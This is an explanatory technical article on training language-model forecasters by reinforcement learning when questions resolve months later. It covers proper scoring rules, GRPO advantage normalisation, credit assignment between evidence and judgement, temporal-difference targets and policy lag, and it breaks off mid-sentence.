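# Training AI forecasters when outcomes arrive months after the prediction

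## How a resolved forecast becomes a training signal

A forecast is a probability given in answer to a question about whether some event will happen by a stated date. A large language model can produce one by reading the question, searching for relevant news, reasoning in text and giving a number between 0 and 1. Researchers also train models for this task by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, a program gives each a numerical reward, and an update to the model makes the better-rewarded outputs more likely. Much of this kind of training on language models uses mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer almost at once. Nobody can check a forecast until the outcome is known, and *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that many questions, such as those about policy decisions or economic indicators, stay open for weeks or months.

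A question's resolution is the moment when someone establishes its outcome, so that its forecasts can be scored. The resolution delay is the calendar time between a forecast and that moment.

Suppose that on 1 March a model is asked whether a parliament will pass a bill by 30 May, 90 days later. The model searches for information, reasons and gives a probability of 0.30.

### Scoring the forecast

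Write $p$ for the forecast and $y$ for the outcome, with $y = 1$ if the event occurs and $y = 0$ if it does not. The usual reward is the Brier score with a minus sign in front:

$$R = -(p - y)^2$$

If the event occurs, the forecast of 0.30 earns $-(0.30 - 1)^2 = -0.49$. If it does not occur, the forecast earns $-(0.30 - 0)^2 = -0.09$. The best possible reward is 0 and the worst is −1. The minus sign turns the Brier score, which measures error, into a reward that training can maximise. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that the literature uses both orientations, so a higher score is better in some papers and worse in others. The scale also varies. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) adds up the squared errors over all possible outcomes, which exactly doubles the numbers for a yes/no question.

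A forecaster who answered 0 would have earned a perfect 0 in the more likely case, so it may seem that the reward favours exaggeration. It does not, and the proof takes two lines. Let $q$ be the true probability of the event given the evidence the model has. Then the expected reward for answering $p$ is

$$-q(1-p)^2 - (1-q)p^2$$
$$= -(p-q)^2 - q(1-q)$$

The last term does not depend on the forecast, and the first reaches its maximum of zero only when $p = q$. With $q = 0.30$, a forecast of 0.30 scores −0.21 on average, while 0.50 scores −0.25 and 0 scores −0.30. Gneiting and Raftery call a scoring rule proper if reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does as well, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

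Some natural-looking rules fail this test. Suppose the reward were the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. With $q = 0.30$, the expected reward is $0.3p + 0.7(1-p)$, or $0.7 - 0.4p$, which is highest at $p = 0$. A model trained on that rule would learn to round every forecast to 0 or 1. Gneiting and Raftery discuss this linear score as intuitively appealing but improper.

The main strictly proper alternative to the Brier score is the log score, the logarithm of the probability placed on the actual outcome. A forecast of 0.30 would earn −1.20 for a yes and −0.36 for a no. The two rules differ most on confident mistakes. If a model answers 0.001 and the event occurs, the Brier reward is about −1 and the log reward about −6.9, and the log reward falls without limit as the answer approaches 0. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained with the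 log score and confined the probabilities to the range from 0.001 to 0.999. In *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines, the forecasting company Mantic reports that training was more stable with the Brier score. Mantic suggests that the score's bounded range is the reason but did not test this.

### The training step

Most of the forecasting work uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to update the model based on its forecasts' scores. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO for mathematics problems. The "policy" is the model, seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to its possible outputs.

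1. The trainers put the same question to the model several times. A language model writes its text in tokens (words or fragments of words) and draws each one at random from a probability distribution, so the attempts differ. One complete attempt, with its searches, its reasoning and its final probability, is a rollout. Forecasting groups tend to be small, with four or eight rollouts, where DeepSeekMath used 64.
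2. Once the question has resolved, a program scores each rollout against the outcome. A rollout that ends without a readable probability typically gets the worst reward, −1.
3. The program subtracts the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward. The difference is the rollout's advantage.
4. The update raises the probability of every token in the rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in those with a negative one, in proportion to the advantage.

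In symbols, for $G$ rollouts with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, the advantage is

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j$$

and, leaving aside some refinements, the model's weights $\theta$ move in the direction

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t})$$

where $\pi_\theta(o_{i,t})$ is the probability that the model gives to the $t$-th token of rollout $i$, given everything before it. The gradient of the log-probability is the direction that makes the token more likely. The advantage decides whether the weights move that way or the opposite way, and how far. Text that came back from a search engine sits in the rollout too, but the model did not write it, so Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, leave those tokens out of the sum.

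Suppose the model made four rollouts on 1 March, which produced forecasts of 0.10, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.60. The table gives each rollout's advantage under both outcomes. The last column averages the two advantages, assuming the true probability is 0.30.

| Forecast | Advantage if yes | Advantage if no | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.355 | +0.145 | −0.005 |
| 0.30 | −0.035 | +0.065 | +0.035 |
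| 0.40 | +0.095 | −0.005 | +0.025 |
| 0.60 | +0.295 | −0.205 | −0.055 |

Neither outcome favours the best forecast, 0.30. A yes pushes the model towards the rollout that said 0.60, and a no pushes it towards the one that said 0.10. The 0.30 rollout comes out ahead only on average over many questions like this one, as the average column shows. Training can rely on that average because each step is tiny and the pushes from different questions add up.

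The group mean estimates the reward the model would usually get on this question. Every rollout gets a poor reward on a hard question, so without subtracting the mean, the update would make good and bad attempts alike less likely. Earlier methods trained a second network to make this estimate, and GRPO saves memory by dropping it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the resulting advantage as entirely a comparison between a completion and the others for the same prompt. If all four rollouts had forecast 0.30, the model would therefore learn nothing from the group, whatever happened by 30 May. Such ties are common with pass/fail rewards, but with the Brier reward two rollouts tie only if they give the same number. Mantic cites this as the reason it could use groups of only eight.

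*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that the score remains proper after the mean is subtracted. On average, the mean-subtracted advantage equals the true advantage times $(G-1)/G$, where $G$ is the number of rollouts, because each rollout's own reward is included in the mean subtracted from it. With four rollouts, the training signal is therefore three quarters as strong but points in the same direction. Ye and colleagues prove the corresponding result for questions with more than two possible outcomes.

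In its original form, described in DeepSeekMath, GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which puts easy and hard questions on a common scale. There is good reason to drop this step when training forecasters. In the example, the standard deviation is about 0.24 if the event occurs and 0.13 if it does not, so dividing enlarges the "no" updates nearly twice as much as the "yes" updates. With the division, the 0.10 rollout has the highest value in the average column, at +0.33 against +0.31 for the 0.30 rollout. Ye and colleagues give a formula for the probability that GRPO with this division in effect rewards, in the limit of large groups. For a model that gives these four answers equally often, the formula yields about 0.19, although the true probability is 0.30.

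Bereket and Leskovec found the same fault in experiments. They trained with the log score, first on synthetic data and then with a 4-billion-parameter language model that predicted the results of gene-perturbation experiments. The language model's expected calibration error, which measures the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. Accuracy at calling the likelier outcome hardly differed (67% and 68%), so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) recommends removing the division for a separate reason, that it gives extra weight to questions on which the rollouts' rewards barely differ. Below, GRPO means the version that only subtracts the mean.

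### Four dates

The training step needs an outcome and a set of rollouts, and it matters a good deal which came first. Four dates distinguish the cases.

The knowledge cutoff is the last date covered by the model's training data. The forecast date is the date as of which the model forecasts, and the model may use only evidence published by then. The resolution date is when someone establishes the outcome, and the update date is when the trainers use the outcome to change the model's weights.

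A live question is one whose outcome nobody knows when the model forecasts it. The model produces its rollouts on the forecast date itself, then the question resolves, then the update follows. With a historical question the resolution comes first. The trainers pick an event that has already happened or failed to happen, set a forecast date in the past, show the model only documents from before that date, and update as soon as the rollouts are complete. The same event can serve in either role:

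| | As a live question | As a historical question |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge cutoff | 31 December | 31 December |
| Forecast date | 1 March | 1 March |
| Resolution date | 30 May | 30 May |
| Model produces the rollouts | 1 March | 1 September |
| Update date | 31 May | 1 September |

The four dates are in the same order in both columns, and only the day the model actually runs differs. In the live case, the trainers must store the rollouts for 90 days and then attach the rewards. In the historical case, they don't have to wait, but the answer already exists, so they must make sure the model cannot access it.

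The model's knowledge cutoff matters most for historical questions. If the cutoff is after 30 May, the training data might include the outcome, and the reward would then favour recall over forecasting. A cutoff between 1 March and 30 May causes a milder form of the same problem, because the training data would include some of what happened during the 90 days. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues therefore trained only on events that resolved after their model's cutoff.

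### Why the delay is unlike that of a long game

Reinforcement learning has long dealt with late rewards, and the standard example is a game such as chess. The player makes dozens of moves and learns only at the end whether it won. Each move affects the positions that follow, so the result depends on all the moves together. The learner has to work out which moves deserve the credit, which gets harder as the number of moves grows.

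The model takes no actions during the 90-day wait in the example. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* defines the state as the question plus the text so far and each new token as an action, and the episode ends when the model stops writing. By that definition, the episode in the example ended on 1 March, perhaps a few minutes after it began. The outcome arrives later, from a process that Turtel and colleagues describe as independent of the model. The stored forecast of 0.30 will receive a reward of −0.49 if the question resolves yes or −0.09 if it resolves no, and these rewards would be the same if the question had resolved overnight.

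Some of the game player's credit assignment problem remains within a rollout, because an early search affects what the model reads later and so what it concludes. GRPO handles this crudely by giving every token in a rollout the same advantage. Bereket and Leskovec observe that this amounts to treating the whole response as a single action. But the problem is no worse for a question that resolves in 90 days than for one that resolves in a day.

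The rule that nothing the model does after the forecast changes the reward has exceptions. A published forecast can influence the people it concerns, and a model that returns to the same question in April with its own notes from March makes its later rewards depend partly on its earlier work. But the rule holds for a single forecast that nobody acts on, so the difficulty must come from other things that change while the rollouts are stored.

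If trainers keep updating the model on other questions, the rollouts from 1 March may come from a policy that is many updates old by 31 May, but the training step described above assumes that the current model wrote them. The available evidence also changes. A search that returned speculation in March returns the outcome in June, so rerunning the forecast fairly requires a record of what the model could have read when it made the forecast.

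The third change is in the pool of questions available for training. A question such as "will it happen by 30 May?" can resolve as yes on any day before the deadline, but it can usually resolve as no only when the deadline passes. If trainers collected all the questions with that deadline that had resolved by 15 April, almost all the answers would be yes, and a model trained on them would learn that events usually happen. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) guarded against this bias in the test set for *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* by including only questions whose originally scheduled closing date had passed.

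## What a single outcome can credit: evidence, judgement, luck and earlier forecasts

When the question about the bill resolves on 30 May, each stored rollout receives one score. A rollout can score well because its searches found the right article, because it judged the article's implications well, or because an unlikely event favoured its forecast. Since every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, training reinforces or discourages the search queries, the reasoning and the final probability together.

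*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) does not grade reasoning separately. Its resolver decides the outcome using only news from after the forecast date, without access to the forecast or the argument for it. This protects the reward from persuasive but empty arguments. However, a rollout that reaches 0.80 through bad reasoning earns the same reward as one that gets there through good reasoning, and only results over many questions can separate the two.

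### Luck

Suppose the model makes two rollouts on a question, with forecasts of 0.6 and 0.8. If the event occurs, the Brier rewards are −0.16 and −0.04. Their mean is −0.10, so the 0.8 rollout has an advantage of +0.06. If the event does not occur, the rewards are −0.36 and −0.64, the mean is −0.50, and the 0.8 rollout has an advantage of −0.14. The 0.6 rollout always has the opposite advantage.

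If the true chance is 0.7, the expected advantage of the 0.8 rollout is $0.7 \times 0.06 - 0.3 \times 0.14 = 0$, as it should be, because both forecasts are off by 0.1. If the true chance is 0.8, the 0.8 rollout is correct and its expected advantage is 0.02. But its advantage on any one question is either +0.06 or −0.14, with a standard deviation of 0.08, four times the average. One time in five the event doesn't occur, and the update then pushes the model away from the correct forecast more than twice as hard as it would have pushed the model towards it if the event had occurred.

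The average advantage over $n$ independent questions of this kind has a standard error of $0.08/\sqrt{n}$, so the expected advantage of 0.02 is two standard errors from zero when $n = 64$. Training updates the forecaster before then, but it takes roughly 64 questions for the accumulated push towards 0.8 to be distinguishable from chance.

For any two forecasts with midpoint $m$ and a true chance $q$, the same calculation gives

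$$n = \frac{4q(1-q)}{(q-m)^2}$$

The distance between the two forecasts cancels out because it scales the signal and the noise equally. Only the distance from their midpoint to the true probability matters. If the true probability is 0.8, comparing forecasts of 0.70 and 0.80 would take 256 questions, and comparing forecasts of 0.78 and 0.80 would take 6,400. Large errors can therefore be corrected with far fewer outcomes than the last few percentage points, which take thousands. Adding rollouts to each question does little to reduce the number of questions needed, because every rollout in a group is scored against the same outcome.

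Subtracting the group mean removes one large source of noise, the difficulty of the question. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, estimated that question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variance in performance in his tests of forecasting systems, so he compared systems only on questions that both had answered. Comparing rollouts within a group is the same kind of paired comparison, because they all answer one question. If the 0.6 forecasts and the 0.8 forecasts came from separate sets of questions, all with a true chance of 0.8, it would take 160 questions in each set to tell the forecasts apart as reliably as 64 shared questions do.

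The figure of 64 also assumes that the questions resolve independently, and real questions often turn on one event. Suppose that all 64 ask which party will win a particular district in the same election. A national swing towards one party would settle many of them together, and if it settled all of them, the 64 outcomes would tell the trainers no more than one. Partial dependence is costly too. If each pair of outcomes has a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ questions are worth

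$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 64 questions are worth about 9, and no number of further questions about that election would bring the total above 10.

Related questions pose a second problem because the answer to one can reveal the answer to another, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes. A model that has just learned who won an election knows a good deal about who won the primaries. Sorting the questions by date removes that leak, but the paper argues that sorting still does not simulate predicting events further ahead.

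Some kinds of event are rare. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes this sparsity from the noise in each outcome, using US presidential elections as its example. They happen every four years, so collecting 64 outcomes would take about 250 years. A model can learn about such events only by generalizing from loosely similar cases, such as elections in other countries. How far this is justified has to be tested empirically and can't be determined from the scoring rule.

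### Dividing by the spread

The original GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With two rollouts, this leaves only the advantage's sign. The 0.8 rollout's advantage of +0.06 after a yes becomes +1, and its advantage of −0.14 after a no becomes −1. If the true chance is 0.7, the 0.8 rollout's average advantage is then $0.7 - 0.3 = +0.4$, although the two forecasts are equally good.

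The higher forecast now scores better on average whenever the event is more likely than not. At a true chance of 0.55, the 0.8 rollout averages +0.1, even though 0.6 is much closer to the true chance. The large penalty for a confident miss had kept the model from exaggerating, but the division shrinks it to the size of the reward for a confident hit.

Larger groups retain more information than the sign, but the pull towards the extremes remains. To find the forecast that the division in effect rewards, the large-group formula from Ye and colleagues divides each outcome's true probability by the spread of the scores which the current model would receive under that outcome, and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the model's forecasts cluster tightly around some value $p$. Under the Brier score, the spread is then proportional to $1-p$ if the event occurs and to $p$ if it does not.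 Putting these into the formula (and ignoring a small constant in the denominator) gives a simple rule for the odds of the rewarded forecast:

$$\frac{q}{1-q} \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Training pulls the model towards odds equal to the true odds multiplied by its current odds. If the true chance is 0.7 and the model already forecasts 0.7, training pulls it to 0.84, then towards 0.93, and then towards 0.97. The model's forecast does not change only when the true chance is 0.5.

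Bereket and Leskovec observed this drift in a deliberately minimal experiment on synthetic data. They sorted 10,000 questions into 20 categories, each with its own true rate of yes answers, and trained a model only to choose one of 99 probabilities, from 0.01 to 0.99, for each category. With the division, the model ended at 0.01 for every category with a true rate below 0.5 and at 0.99 for every category with a true rate above 0.5. Without the division, it learned the true rates. The experiment used the log score, and they calculated a similar bias for the Brier score.

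Ye and colleagues ran the corresponding test on a full forecasting agent that searches for its own evidence and answers questions with several options. They trained it four times, once for each combination of reward (Brier score or log score) and division (with or without). Their Brier score adds the squared errors over all the options, so it runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. With the Brier reward, the final score was 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without it. With the log reward, it was 0.779 with the division and 0.687 without it.

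Both runs with the division ended with worse scores than the untrained model's 0.731. In the Brier run, this was partly because 121 of 3,188 forecasts were invalid and received the worst score. The log run had only 10 invalid forecasts but scored even worse. Neither comparison showed a significant difference in how often the model ranked the correct option first, but the probabilities had become too extreme, which worsened the scores.

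With more than two options, the division doesn't necessarily cause overconfidence. Under the proof by Ye and colleagues, it may flatten a forecast or move probability from one option to another, depending on which outcomes have the widest spread of scores. The division is guaranteed to sharpen the forecast if the more likely outcomes also have the narrower spread. The proof also assumes that all rollouts have the same evidence, but in a real group each rollout does its own searches and reads different things.

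### Evidence and judgement

Those differences in what each rollout has read raise the question of how much credit belongs to the search. Ye and colleagues answer it by defining three probabilities. Let $q$ be the best forecast that anyone could make from everything published by the forecast date, $h$ the best forecast from the material which the model actually found, and $p$ the forecast it gave. For a yes/no question under the Brier score, the average loss compared with the ideal forecaster is

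$$E[(q-p)^2] = E[(q-h)^2] + E[(h-p)^2]$$

The first term on the right is the information gap, which better searching would reduce. The second is the reporting gap, which better judgement would reduce.

Suppose that by 1 March one newspaper has reported how a small coalition party will vote on the bill. A forecaster who reads the article should forecast 0.8 if the party supports the bill and 0.2 if it opposes it. Before reading the article, the forecaster should consider support and opposition equally likely. A rollout that misses the article should therefore forecast 0.5, but suppose it forecasts 0.6. Its average loss is half of $(0.8-0.6)^2$ plus half of $(0.2-0.6)^2$, which is 0.10. Missing the article accounts for 0.09 of that, and misjudging the remaining evidence accounts for 0.01.

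If the bill then passes, the rollout earns −0.16, and nobody could recover the 0.09 and the 0.01 from that number. The split exists only as an average over many cases, and it assumes that nothing about the outcome has leaked into the model's evidence. Training can still reward the search, because only some rollouts in a group will find the article. Those that find and follow it will forecast in the right direction more often, so over many questions the update makes searches that find such articles more likely.

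To see how much of each skill a model learns this way, Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model with 106 billion parameters, on 1,028 resolved events from the prediction market Polymarket. Each event had several forecast dates, giving 3,965 event-date tasks, which came from Forecast-Dojo, an environment for replaying past events. The model made 16 rollouts per task, in which it could search and read news articles from before the forecast date and run Python code. On 230 later events, training lowered the Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 and raised the share of questions on which the model ranked the correct outcome first from 41.6% to 50.5%.

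They then saved the articles that the untrained and the trained model had each retrieved for the test questions, and gave them to four models that could not search. The table shows the Brier scores of these four models (lower is better).

| Reader | No articles | Articles found by the untrained model | Articles found by the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.725 | 0.623 | 0.612 |
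| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.763 | 0.649 | 0.638 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, trained | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |

Every reader did better with the trained model's articles, by 0.011 to 0.016. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no part in the training, so the articles must have been more useful in general, not merely suited to the model that found them. The difference between the last two rows is the effect of better judgement, which is 0.060 with the untrained model's articles and 0.058 with the trained model's. Better judgement therefore helped about four times as much as better evidence.

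Without any articles, the trained model still leads by 0.035, which is more than half of the reporting gain. Some of what it learned must therefore be general habit, such as better starting probabilities or less exaggeration. The rest of the gain suggests that it also draws more from what it reads. Better searching and better reporting together improve the score by 0.074 in this experiment, compared with an improvement of 0.105 in the full test. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because models in the full test could run code and received the worst score for an unusable answer, while the readers' unusable answers were scored as an even split over the options.

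It is less clear why searching improved so little. The reward may teach searching poorly, because a search affects the score only through the steps that follow it. Or the untrained model may already have found most of the useful material in the archive. Reading the articles it found improved its forecasts by 0.099, compared with having no articles. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing the best forecast that the whole archive supports, which nobody can observe.

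Training on judgement alone may even make a model worse at searching. Ye and colleagues also trained GLM-4.5-Air with an earlier method, OpenForecaster, in which the model receives a fixed set of passages during training and never searches. When they let the trained model search, it made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model, and its Brier score on the Forecast-Dojo questions was 0.765, worse than with no training. It did improve on a second benchmark, FutureX. Part of the poor result may come from the answer format, because OpenForecaster's model gives one answer with a confidence, and the evaluation had to spread the remaining probability evenly over the other options.

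Some systems get more from an outcome than one number per rollout. *When Tomorrow Becomes Today* (Hu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for numerical time series that records its intermediate choices before the result is known. It stores the forecasts of several statistical models, several candidate plans for combining and correcting them, and the size of the adjustment it made. When the actual value arrives, the agent scores every model and plan, including those it did not use. It can also work out how large the adjustment should have been. If the weighted average of the models was 100, the chosen plan proposed 110 and the actual value was 104, the right adjustment was 40% of the proposed one.

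The agent then separately updates its trust in the models, its choice among plans and its typical adjustment, while the language model stays fixed. The agent had lower errors than a version with fixed rules in all eight domains that Hu and colleagues tested. The method relies on the agent's choice of forecast not affecting the outcome, which makes it fair to score the alternatives the agent didn't choose.

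The experiment with saved articles suggests how a text-based forecaster could do something similar. If several readers forecast from each of several sets of articles, differences between forecasts from the same set reflect judgement, and differences between the sets' average forecasts reflect evidence. Ye and colleagues used four sets from each model and four readings per set, but only to measure the gains. Using this method to calculate training rewards would multiply the computation needed for every question, and luck in the single outcome would still affect every reading's score.

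A forecaster can also learn from why an event happened. In *ForecastCompass* (2026), the agent works through a resolved question again with evidence published after the resolution, then uses the second account to identify strengths and weaknesses in the original forecast. For example, journalists may report in June that the small coalition party decided the vote, which a reward of −0.16 doesn't convey. The risk is hindsight, because a clue that looks decisive in June may have deserved little weight in March. Checking whether it deserved more would require other questions with similar clues. A model can also often earn a good reward on a yes/no question without reasoning properly, so *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* proposes additional rewards for consistent reasoning and for correct answers to related questions, neither of which needs hindsight.

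### Several forecasts of one event

A single outcome can also score forecasts from several dates. Suppose the model forecasts the bill's passage at 0.30 on 1 March, 0.45 on 1 April and 0.70 on 1 May, and the bill passes. All three forecasts receive a reward based on that outcome. The model can still learn to give different answers on different dates. Perhaps 30% of questions that look like this one did on 1 March will resolve yes, compared with perhaps 70% of those that look like it did on 1 May, so the average reward favours a different forecast in each situation.

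Ye and colleagues tested the value of the extra dates by training a second model on the same 1,028 events with only one date for each, chosen so that early, middle and late dates were equally common. It scored 0.668 on the test questions, against 0.626 for the model trained on all 3,965 event-date tasks. The advantage of training on several dates was greatest for forecasts made long before the event closed:

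| Days from forecast to close | Brier improvement from training on several dates |
|---|---|
| More than 14 | 0.072 |
| 7 to 14 | 0.051 |
| 3 to 7 | 0.035 |
| Less than 3 | 0.017 |

The extra dates did not help average out luck, because both models learned from the same 1,028 outcomes. If a surprising yes skewed the update for March, it also skewed the updates for April and May. Ye and colleagues therefore computed their confidence intervals by resampling whole events, keeping each event's dates and rollouts together. The extra dates did make the evidence more varied. Both models had the same number of rollouts per training step, so over equal numbers of steps the single-date model saw each of its tasks about four times as often. Some of the difference between the models may therefore come from the single-date model's less varied practice rather than from any particular benefit of following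 an event over time.

In the version that did best, the model started afresh on each date. Ye and colleagues also trained a version that kept a notebook of its current estimate, evidence and open questions for use on the next date. The notebook did not improve the score, which was 0.630, and each training step took about 2.3 times as long.

They suggest that the reward is the reason the notebook was not worthwhile. Suppose the model notes on 1 March that a committee will vote on 12 April and that the result will matter. The note does nothing for the March forecast, but it could greatly improve the one for 1 May. Their training rule assigns the note's tokens only the advantage of the March forecast. If that forecast was poor, the update makes the useful note less likely. One remedy would be to credit the note with the rewards of all the later forecasts it could have influenced. They leave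 this to future work, so their results don't show whether better credit would have made the notebook worthwhile.

### Learning from the next forecast

So far, the forecaster has learned from a forecast only after the outcome arrived. In *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, Sutton (1988) proposed also learning from later forecasts made before the outcome is known. His example is a forecaster who predicts every day of the week whether it will rain on Saturday. If the forecast is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, a temporal-difference method raises the forecast for days like Monday without waiting for Saturday.

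The table applies this to the three forecasts of the bill, which then passed. The middle column of errors is a compromise explained below.

| Forecast date | Forecast | Error against the outcome | Error with later changes halved ($\lambda = 0.5$) | Error against the next forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 1 April | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 1 May | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

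A forecast's error against the outcome is the sum of all later changes. For the 1 March forecast, it is $0.15 + 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.70$. Outcome-based training moves that forecast by 0.70, while the simplest temporal-difference method, TD(0), moves it only by the first change, 0.15. Sutton connected the two methods by weighting each successive change by a further factor of $\lambda$, a parameter between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 1$ the method gives the same updates as outcome-based training (for a linear model whose weights change only at the end of each sequence), and at $\lambda = 0$ it uses only the next forecast.

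A learner can sometimes learn more from a forecast than from the actual outcome, as Sutton illustrates with a board game. A player knows from long experience that a certain position loses 90% of the time. In one game the player reaches a new position, which leads to the bad one, and then wins anyway. A learner trained on outcomes would rate the new position as good, while a temporal-difference learner would rate it as bad because it led to a bad position. The second lesson is more sensible, since the lucky win came later and had nothing to do with the new position.

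He confirmed the advantage in a small simulation. A marker starts in the middle of a row of five positions and moves left or right at random until it leaves the row, and the learner estimates the chance that it leaves on the right. He made 100 training sets of ten walks each. When the learners went over each set repeatedly until their estimates settled, TD(0) had the lowest error and outcome-based learning the highest. Outcome-based learning fitted the ten observed walks best, but it also fitted their chance variation. When the learners saw each set only once, the best value of $\lambda$ was about 0.3 rather than 0, because TD(0) passes information back only one step at a time.

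The game example also shows when the method fails. Suppose the bad position usually loses, but always wins when the new position came before it. The temporal-difference learner would still give the new position a low value, because its estimate for the bad position does not depend on how the game got there. A forecaster that starts afresh on every date can fail in the same way. If the March rollout found the article about the coalition party and the April rollout missed it, the April forecast is a worse target than the March forecast it would correct.

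Chance differences between rollouts can also be larger than the effect of news. In one of Murphy's examples, five runs of his agent on the same question produced forecasts with a standard deviation of 0.20 because their searches took different directions. A rise from 0.30 to 0.45 between single rollouts could easily be due to chance. Across market questions, the average standard deviation was much lower, at 0.094 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it fell to 0.030 when the agent kept a structured record of its beliefs. Averaging several rollouts on each date would make the later forecast a steadier target.

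Models also tend to overreact to news. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, gave small reasoning models a chronological series of news items about a question. The models often changed their forecasts in response to minor items when the reference forecasters had not changed theirs. A temporal-difference method would also train the model to anticipate these changes in its earlier forecasts. The changes would average out if they went up as often as down, though training would need more questions. If they went mostly one way, the model would learn to make earlier forecasts with the same bias.

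### Market prices as early targets

The bias of a later forecast and the number of comparable questions determine whether training on that forecast saves time or passes on its errors. Suppose the true probability on 1 March is 0.30, and news during March will move it to 0.15 or 0.45 with equal chance. The April probability is 0.30 on average, so a model that learns to predict it also learns 0.30. The April probability has a standard deviation of 0.15, compared with 0.46 for a yes/no outcome. Trainers would therefore need about nine times as many outcomes as April probabilities to estimate the average with the same precision, and the outcomes would not arrive until 30 May.

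If the April forecasts are 0.05 too high, the model will learn 0.35, and training on more questions will not correct the error. The mean squared error of the learned probability is $0.21/n$ when the model learns from $n$ outcomes and $0.0225/n + 0.0025$ when it learns from $n$ of the biased forecasts. These are equal at 75 questions, so outcomes are the better target only when there are more than 75.

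*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* reaches a similar conclusion for prediction markets. Its example is a question asked in December about a spacecraft launch the following spring, with an important test in February. The December price, the February price after the test and the outcome can each serve as the target for the December forecast. The paper recommends the December price when there are few similar events and the outcome when there are many. In its simulations, the February price is sometimes better than either. It reflects the test result, which traders could only guess in December, but is not affected by the luck remaining in the launch itself.

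The model's own later forecasts are riskier targets for training its earlier ones, because they share its errors. If the model overestimates how often parliaments pass bills, its April forecast is too high for the same reason as its March forecast, and the difference between them does not correct the error. A model that answered 0.5 on every date would have no temporal-difference error until the question resolved. Only the last forecast before resolution is compared with the outcome, and the correction must then spread back to earlier forecasts one date at a time, over many questions.

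A market price comes from other people, who have money at stake. In tests by Ye and colleagues, it was also a better forecast than their model produced. Even after training, the model's log score was on average 0.40 worse than the market's on the same dates, so the model could still have learned from the price. But training a model only to match prices makes it hard for the model to outperform the market. Agents that can see the current price also have little to learn from it as a target, since they could copy it. A price from a month later avoids this problem because it includes news that the model had to anticipate. Many questions worth asking have no market, though, so they lack this source of early feedback.

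Trainers could also update the model on a later price first and complete the update when the outcome arrives. This works with the Brier reward because each rollout's advantage changes linearly with the target. If the price is 0.75 a month after the forecasts of 0.6 and 0.8, the 0.8 rollout gets a provisional advantage of +0.01. When the question resolves, the trainers add +0.05 for a yes or −0.15 for a no, which brings the total to the +0.06 or −0.14 that the outcome alone would have given. The sum is exact only if the model has not changed between the two updates, and it will have changed if it kept training on other questions.

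## How a forecast goes stale while it waits

How much a model changes between a forecast and its outcome depends on what the trainers do in the meantime. The resolution delay doesn't measure this change, so two further measures are useful. Policy lag is the number of training updates between producing a rollout and learning from it. Policy drift is how far the current model's output probabilities have moved from those of the model that made the rollout. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses both terms for systems that keep updating a model while other computers produce rollouts with older copies of it.

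| After the forecast | Delay | Lag | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody updates the model for 90 days | 90 days | 0 | None |
| The trainers update it hourly for a day | 1 day | 24 updates | Unknown until measured |
| The trainers update it ten times a day for 90 days | 90 days | 900 updates | Unknown until measured |

Lag counts updates regardless of their size. If the trainers in the last row combined each day's ten updates into one, the lag would fall from 900 to 90, but the model might have moved just as far. Drift measures the movement itself. One way to calculate it is to take the $T$ tokens that the model wrote in the stored rollout and average the absolute change in their log-probabilities:

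$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left|\log \pi_{\text{now}}(o_t)-\log \pi_{\text{then}}(o_t)\right|$$

A token whose probability has fallen from 0.50 to 0.45 contributes 0.105 to this measure. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) applies it to long rollouts interrupted by model updates, because several updates may barely change the probabilities of the text already written. The calculation needs the probabilities from the day of the forecast. FlashREINFORCE stores them with each rollout, because the software that trains a model can give slightly different probabilities from the software that generates its text.

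### Waiting for outcomes or training on

Trainers can avoid the lag by forecasting one batch of questions, waiting for it to resolve, and updating the model before forecasting again. With a 90-day delay, this allows about four rounds a year. If they accept the lag, they can forecast and update every day, using outcomes as they arrive.

A rough calculation shows how large the lag would be. Han and colleagues used 500 questions a day with four rollouts each, on questions due to resolve the next day. If the questions took 90 days instead, the number of rollouts awaiting an outcome would be

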